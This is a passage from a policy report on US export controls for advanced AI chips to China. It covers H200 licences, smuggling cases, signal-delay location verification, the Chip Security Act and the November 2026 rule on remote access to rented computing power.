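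Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* breaks down part of the total. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, the internet company, and 75,000 for Alibaba, which had sought about 950,000. The search company Baidu got 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military, but only Tencent was on it when BIS gave its approval. The H200 rule excludes military end users as the EAR define them and does not refer to the Pentagon's list, so a company on the list can still qualify. Listed companies accounted for over 30 per cent of the approved chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reported that Chris McGuire, a former US government employee, found that "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department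 answered that the rule had added significant national security requirements.

Deliveries were much smaller, and none had taken place by May 2026. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000 H200s as of August.

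By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It had reportedly tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70:30, and warned companies against buying foreign chips unless they had to. In July officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

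This would help to explain a stockpile in Hong Kong. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November for permission to enter the mainland, in a report AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived by indirect routes.

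Nvidia's reported sales look too low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. AsiaOne's figures put the price of a server with eight H200s at about 2 million yuan in late 2025, or roughly $37,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Even at half that price, 600,000 chips would have cost about $11 billion. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, and at most about $1 billion in the previous quarter. It may not yet have recorded revenue from many of the chips in Hong Kong, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two people said.

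On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, including those with American approval. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

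### The argument that sales keep China dependent

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies will build on American technology if they can buy it, and that a ban shields Chinese suppliers from competition. Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration also stressed that the chips were generations behind the latest, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

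A former congressman used a historical example to make the case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and American companies lost business. He sees the same pattern in the growth of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

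Huawei's growth is consistent with his argument, but he gives no source for the numbers, and American controls are only one possible cause. The Chinese government was also limiting imports in the same months. Tang and Tran describe its effort to reduce reliance on American technology as long-standing, and they saw no sign that the H200 decision was changing it. They expected the imports to meet demand temporarily while Chinese factories expanded. Beijing's instructions in July fit that prediction, since they let companies use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and left most of the inference market to Chinese suppliers.

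The orders companies placed when they could buy are better evidence of dependence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. They evidently still wanted Nvidia's products, perhaps because their engineers already use its software. It is less clear whether this gives the United States any leverage. To use it, the government would have to threaten to cut off supply, and every such threat gives China another reason to replace American chips. Chinese buyers had already been suddenly cut off from the H20 in April 2025.

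### The argument that sales add computing power

Opponents of the sales point to China's limited production. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the roughly one million H200s allowed by the rule would be more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, which puts expected output below about 500,000. Huawei's reported 572,000 chips in six months seems to contradict this, but that total could include weaker models, while the estimate covers only chips comparable to the H200. If Huawei's figure is right and most of its chips are close to the H200, the estimate was far too low and the case for withholding the H200 is weaker.

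ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s by August. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would need almost ten months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Diffusion Rule. Tencent's full allowance of 150,000 chips would need about 20 days at the same rate, if they were all H200s in one cluster. The licences could therefore have made a large difference to individual Chinese developers, but the chips known to have arrived by August made a modest one.

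Witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 said China was not about to overtake the United States in AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). But they warned that wider access to American chips could greatly advance China's AI and military ambitions.

### Whether chip controls slow China down

Prices suggest that advanced chips are scarce in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million for one with Blackwell chips. The H200 price is poor evidence of the effect of American controls, because the United States had licensed far more H200s than China let in. The Blackwell price is better evidence, since the United States still barred those chips.

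Scarce chips do not necessarily mean weaker models. The closest thing to a direct measurement is the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which involved the UK AI Security Institute. The Chinese model was much worse than the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws. This gap is consistent with chip controls working, but differences in training data, staff or methods could also explain it. A Chinese developer may also have had a stronger, unreleased model.

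The timing also limits what the tests can show about the H200 rule. Very few H200s had reached China by July, so the result is at best a baseline from before the sales. Opponents of the sales would have had stronger evidence if Chinese models had narrowed the gap quickly after their developers received hundreds of thousands of H200s. A before-and-after comparison may never be possible, because Beijing kept most of the chips out and Nvidia then stopped shipping them.

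### The bills in Congress

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American companies the chance to buy AI chips before exporters could sell them to China. It was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill until Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The H200 rule has a similar supply condition, but it has the exporter certify that American customers will not have to wait, whereas the Act would have let those customers claim the chips themselves.

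The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in licensing. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, when it covered chips at least as capable as the H20. Under the procedure Kasanmascheff describes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the Commerce Department would notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution in that time. A president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

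The House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Mast, approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) compares the act to the review of foreign arms sales that Congress has carried out since 1976, and says the bill would write important parts of the H200 rule into law. The committee's text would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

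Support grew in November 2026 amid scrutiny of Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for export violations. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House was by then working with lawmakers on the text and had added provisions on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the revised ban as permanent, while Eastland, writing a few days later, says it would cover chips of Blackwell calibre for at least 18 months. Such a ban would begin one generation above the H200. Trump has repeatedly said he does not want China to have Blackwell chips, so the ban's main effect would be to stop him or his successor from allowing those sales while it lasted.

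People familiar with the talks told Eastland that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to put the act into the final defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century.

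## Checking where chips are: location verification and the Chip Security Act

Export licensing only screens buyers who apply for a licence. Smugglers order advanced chips through a company in a country with looser restrictions, then ship them on to China. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Methods of finding out are called location verification. The Chip Security Act, part of the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act, would require some form of it for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

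### How chips reach China

Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know that it plans to divert them. They are not allowed to ignore warning signs, but they rarely see the later sales.

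In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that the servers went from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and that the group sent some of them to China in unmarked boxes, including about $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. Avellar and Grunewald write that the defendants allegedly set up non-working copies of the missing servers to deceive inspectors, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. Prosecutors have yet to prove these claims in court.

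American authorities made another arrest on 1 October 2026, in what looks like a simpler scheme. They accuse a man of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China using paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published figures measure different things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips worth $5–7 billion reached China illegally in 2024. FDD Action (2026), another supporter, cites a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the non-profit C4ADS identified only $13.4 million worth of chips moving along regional smuggling routes between 2022 and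 2025.

C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, but the purchases do not prove that any hardware was diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of its chips there.

Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 140,000 diverted chips, which is more than a quarter of the comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Even if the true number were a fifth of that, 28,000 H100s in one cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half months at 40 per cent of peak speed.

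### Locating a chip by signal delay

The leading technical proposal uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a trusted "landmark" server at a known location, and a chip that holds a secret number, its private key, which no other chip has. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip combines this number with its private key to make a digital signature, and sends the signature back.
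3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key. A valid signature shows that this particular chip replied, and that it did so after the server sent the number.
4. The server uses the time between sending and receiving to calculate how far away the chip could be.

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, or 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to go out and come back, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much closer than that, because light moves about a third more slowly through glass fibre, cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to sign its response, all of which add delay.

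In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres away, and the island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000. A chip in Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection, and its owner could only make the reply slower. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

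A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip in southern China could produce a 30-millisecond round trip to Singapore, but so could one in a Malaysian data centre with a congested connection. A slow reply does give officials a reason to repeat the check or send someone to the site, and measurements from several servers can narrow down where the chip might be.

The method works worst near borders. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a server in the city could rule out a move across the border only if the chip signed and returned its reply within about a millisecond. For such places, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding information from internet providers about their network layouts.

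The private key must never leave the chip. If smugglers could copy it, they could ship the chip to Shenzhen and still pass every check by having an ordinary computer in Malaysia sign in its place. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen, and the answer would arrive too late. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes stronger protection, a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a separate secure processor, which would destroy the chip if someone tried to extract the key. It estimates that development would take one to two years, and that mass production and retrofitting would take another year.

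Other ways to locate a chip are more precise but easier to fake. A chip could report its location using satellite positioning, but the chip's owner controls the equipment that supplies the reading. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rates signal delay as harder to fake than satellite positioning, radio tags or internet addresses.

A successful check establishes roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. A restricted company that rents chips in an approved data centre would therefore go undetected. A server also cannot reach a chip that is switched off, in a crate or disconnected from the internet, so the checks do not cover the journey from the factory to the data centre. Smugglers could also keep their chips offline, so the system needs a rule about how long a chip may go without responding before somebody investigates.

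### Inspectors, records and informers

An inspector can check things that a location signal doesn't show, such as whose staff run the building. But BIS has few inspectors. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They compared the methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year, and rated them by judgement rather than from trials.

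| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | How a smuggler could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Forge papers or hide behind a chain of companies |
| Visiting the site | High | Show replicas, or bring in chips for the day |
| Inspecting by video | Medium | Stage the scene or generate fake video |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back at short notice | High | Keep the diverted chips close enough to fetch |
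| Measuring signal delay | High | Extract the keys, or go offline and blame a fault |

The methods fail in different ways, so there is a good case for combining them. The non-working replicas in the Super Micro case could have satisfied an inspector who counted boxes, but they could not have signed a challenge. An inspector can also find out whether a chip that does not respond is broken or missing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal delay as the routine check and sending inspectors when a site is high-risk or something looks wrong.

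Both need a registry of which chips should be where. BIS's licence and shipping records show what a company has received over the years, but not what is in its racks today. Companies with validated end-user status for their data centres already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but most other buyers do not.

People inside a smuggling network are another source of information. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible tip. The bill still needed House approval. Rewards would work even where chips never connect to the internet, but only if someone involved is willing to talk.

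### Chips that limit themselves

A location check leaves a smuggled chip working. Several proposals would change this by building a control into the chip:

- Geofencing: the chip works out where it is and restricts itself in a forbidden country.
- Operating licences: the chip needs a fresh signed certificate at regular intervals, and stops if none arrives.
- Networking limits: the chip can exchange data with only so many others, which makes it a poor component for a large training cluster.

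An operating licence would solve the problem of silent chips, since a smuggled chip kept offline would soon stop working. But it would also let whoever issues the licences shut down a foreign data centre in a political dispute, and a criminal who stole the issuer's signing key might keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends both geofencing and periodic licences, but accepts that they would only reduce the number of working smuggled chips and could not replace export controls.

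Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, does not include this measure. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose operating licences for advanced processors in 2027.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

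Supporters introduced the bill in May 2025, and it became less strict over the following year. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before any covered chip went abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records, days after the Super Micro charges. Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, then offered a text in June that requires a way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but lets the Commerce Department choose the method. Acceptable methods include:

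- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of them or another organisation the department considers reliable
- signal-delay checks through a landmark server
- any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted

The department could require more in some regions than in others. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and make companies report when a check fails or someone has tampered with a chip.

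The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on the available methods, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to issue the final one. If it used all 270 days, it would have 95 left to collect comments and issue the final rule. Within two years it would also have to assess stronger methods, and it could take another two years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first rule would be due in late 2027, and any stronger requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

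The June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to the hardware. It does not cover chips in the United States or chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The department could waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and further conditions were met.

This flexibility is the main weakness that Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, identifies in the March version. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the bill requires "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or unannounced, so a company with advance notice could rearrange its stock before the auditors arrive. The objection is strong after the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department could address it in the final rule by requiring surprise visits or signal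 checks, but the bill does not oblige it to.

The bill was not yet law. Like the AI Overwatch Act, it was due to go into the final defence bill in early December 2026, and according to Eastland its text would have few changes.

### What Nvidia has built, and what it has not

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

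Nvidia had already built much of what the bill describes. By December 2025 it had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program that sends readings such as temperature, power use and faults from their servers to an Nvidia cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that on Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, the program confirms cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it collects readings but does not confirm that the hardware is genuine.

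The software only monitors chips, and Nvidia says its chips have no remote off switch or built-in tracker. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, expected a voluntary tool to do little to reduce smuggling, because operators with something to hide could decline to install it.

Nvidia made use of the software less voluntary in November 2026, as the Megaspeed investigation drew attention in Washington. Early that month it reportedly told new cloud partners in Southeast Asia that they had to use the software to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to Nvidia's chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software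 then covered more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

That may still be fewer chips than smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, if the estimate of 140,000 is right. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalty is for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A company that orders servers through a front is also unlikely to ask for partner status. A legal requirement on every exported chip would reach more of these buyers than a condition of Nvidia's partner programme.

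### Whether tracking is safe, affordable and acceptable to buyers

Industry groups want the technology validated at global scale before the government requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that this demand is circular, because the groups oppose the deployment that would test the technology, and that prototypes already work on H100s. Nvidia's own product has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it has not shown that the method can withstand a determined attack, because most of its users are cooperative customers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than hardware protections, but argues that they would still deter large diversions because a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is convincing if each chip needs a separate physical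 attack, but much less so if one software flaw exposes every key.

Any new function on a chip could also give attackers a new way in. Supporters answer that data-centre chips already send out temperature and power readings, and that location adds little to these. The risk depends on what the function can do. If a system only reports locations, an attacker who took it over could learn where a company's chips are or falsify the reports. An attacker who controlled a remote off switch could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. The June text keeps to the safer function, location reporting.

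Cost seems to be a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald expect signal checks to be relatively cheap because the checks would rely on chips' existing ability to prove their identity, whereas site visits take a lot of labour. Companies would still have to maintain the software, investigate false alarms and keep records. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest of the methods in the bill.

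Foreign buyers' trust is harder to win through engineering. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, giving Americans hidden access to Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. Beijing has an interest in opposing a system meant to catch smuggling into China, but a customer in Jakarta or Riyadh could reasonably ask the same question. Such a customer can read the open-source program's code but must largely take the chip's inner workings on trust, and may suspect that a future Congress will add the off switch that the current one left out. Foster's plan for operating licences makes that suspicion harder to dismiss. But the June text also calls for the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for countries whose chips carry the new mechanisms, so some buyers might accept tracking to get more chips.

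## Rented computing power: the remote access rule of November 2026

Tracking chips does not stop a Chinese company from renting in a third country the advanced American chips it cannot buy. BIS tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule binds companies at once, but the agency still takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027, and may revise it.

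### Why renting was outside the regulations

BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS took the same view of hosted software, so a foreign customer could use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

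In the 2023 chip rules, BIS required a licence for chips sent to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly in the following years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, and attributes much of this to demand from China. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance, described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), confirming that the licence requirement for Chinese companies applied worldwide. The guidance concerned chips sold to those companies and their foreign subsidiaries, and did not settle whether the requirement also applied to rented chips.

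The investigation of Megaspeed drew more attention to the subject. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, describes Megaspeed as a data-centre business in Singapore that Nvidia supplies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The US government had reportedly wanted to restrict exports to Megaspeed by listing it (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Neither the suspected diversion of chips nor the espionage alleged in some press reports has been proven. Huang had earlier given an assurance that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's chips, but a count shows only that the chips are in their racks, not who was using them.

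Officials disagreed about whether to regulate renting. In its announcement, BIS (2026) called the rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a rule from the Commerce Department. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign of a split within the government.

### Two tests for a data centre

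The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for a company based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The rule applies to data centres in every foreign country, including American allies. No licence exception is available unless BIS provides one, and officials decide applications case by case.

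BIS also announced a broad reading of the 2023 requirement, in section 744.23(a)(3). It said that an exporter sends chips "for" a Chinese company if that company buys them, directly or indirectly, or is the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. This test seems to apply whatever the size of the data centre. The two tests can give different answers:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the total? |
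|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 700 | No | Yes |

A "yes" in either column means the supplier needs a licence. The new test therefore matters most for large data centres that do a minority of their business with Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia had told operators earlier in November that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That requirement is close to the older test. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet it and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what the new threshold allows.

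Lawyers describe the threshold differently when several Chinese companies rent from the same operator. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access received by "companies" covered by the rule, which suggests adding their access together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead refers to access for "a" company. If BIS counted each customer separately, ten of them could rent 750 H100s each without triggering the new requirement.

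A licence to rent out chips may be easier to get than a licence to sell the same chips. Katten explains that officials still presume denial for most direct sales to Chinese companies, apart from the H200 and similar chips. If a data centre in Japan applies to rent Blackwell chips to a Chinese company, officials will judge the application on its facts. BIS has not said which facts count, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The policy may be more lenient partly because an operator can end a rental contract, while a buyer in China keeps its chips.

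### What 758 H100s can do

National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 or H200 at 15,832, so a data centre would exceed the threshold with 758 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The same calculation gives 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 223 of the newer B300s. Four of the 72-chip GB300 racks that Nvidia sells for large data centres are enough to reach the threshold. The threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that one buyer could have received under the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception, although that exception limited purchases, not rentals.

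At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. A Chinese company that stayed below the new limit at one site therefore could not train a model to that threshold there in any useful time.

It could still train a substantial model. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

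operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In 90 days, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training V3, which it released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, the version of the H100 with slower links. At the same speed, 758 chips would finish in about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run. V3 was one of the best open-weight models of its time but was almost two years old when BIS issued the rule.

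Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training one. At 35 H100s per copy, 758 H100s would hold 21 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3. A company could also use them to fine-tune an existing open-weight model. The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how long they use it, so a customer that rents 750 H100s for a year can do twelve times as much computing as one that rents them for a month.

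### Knowing the customer's customer

BIS made it harder for companies that supply data centres to claim they did not know of a prohibited use. A chip supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer (KYC) checks and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. BIS said it included control to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

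If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that, even without this presumption, knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of such use. A supplier that suspects a prohibited use therefore cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask.

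The checks must also extend beyond the company that signs the rental contract. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as including a customer outside the D:5 countries that trains or helps train models for a D:5 company, or provides models to it. A Korean start-up that rented 2,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese carmaker would therefore be covered. It is less clear whether "providing" a model includes selling access to it over the internet. If it does, the rule could affect an operator whose customer runs a chatbot with Chinese corporate subscribers.

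BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a unit, so operators cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing chips between buildings. The link can be physical or digital. Suppose a Chinese customer rents 500 H100s in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, but if the operator runs them as one system, the total is about 15.8 million and the rule applies.

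The duties continue after delivery. An operator in Norway might buy chips for local customers in 2026 and sign a large Chinese customer in 2027. BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Norway, so the operator would need an American licence even if someone else had imported the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn recipients about this requirement. Katten advises banks that finance data centres to check export compliance before they lend, and it advises operators to write audit and termination rights into their contracts. Such contracts could help BIS, which has few inspectors abroad.

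### The 90-day transition and the exemption for recommender systems

Data centres that already provided more than the threshold to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is apparently not enough, and BIS has not explained what happens to operators whose applications are still pending at the deadline. Comments on the rule close 29 days before the deadline, so BIS would have to move quickly to clarify this in time.

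BIS exempted computing power provided only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. Online shops and social media companies use them to choose what each customer sees. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exemption would therefore suit a company such as ByteDance for the recommendations TikTok depends on, but would not cover its AI models that produce text and video. The supplier must report details of the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier carried out.

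The same chips can run a recommender system and later train a language model. To establish that a customer uses them "exclusively" for recommendations, the operator would need some knowledge of the programs the customer runs, which customers may resist sharing for commercial reasons. Katten also found that the rule's preamble contradicts the exemption. BIS states there that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, which would make the exemption useless to existing customers after February. Katten recommends that companies confirm with BIS that the exemption is available before relying on it.

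### Licences for Southeast Asia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. Officials decide case by case, considering how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries to which exports of these chips now require a licence regardless of the end user.

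A supplier needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that the supplier reports the sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. This gives American companies a commercial advantage, but they are still subject to section 744.24 if they rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

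The licence requirement would make some smuggling harder. If a buyer like the intermediary in the Super Micro case now ordered servers for one of the five countries, officials could examine the buyer first. But officials cleared New Matrix, with its empty building near Beijing, under the same kind of licensing system.

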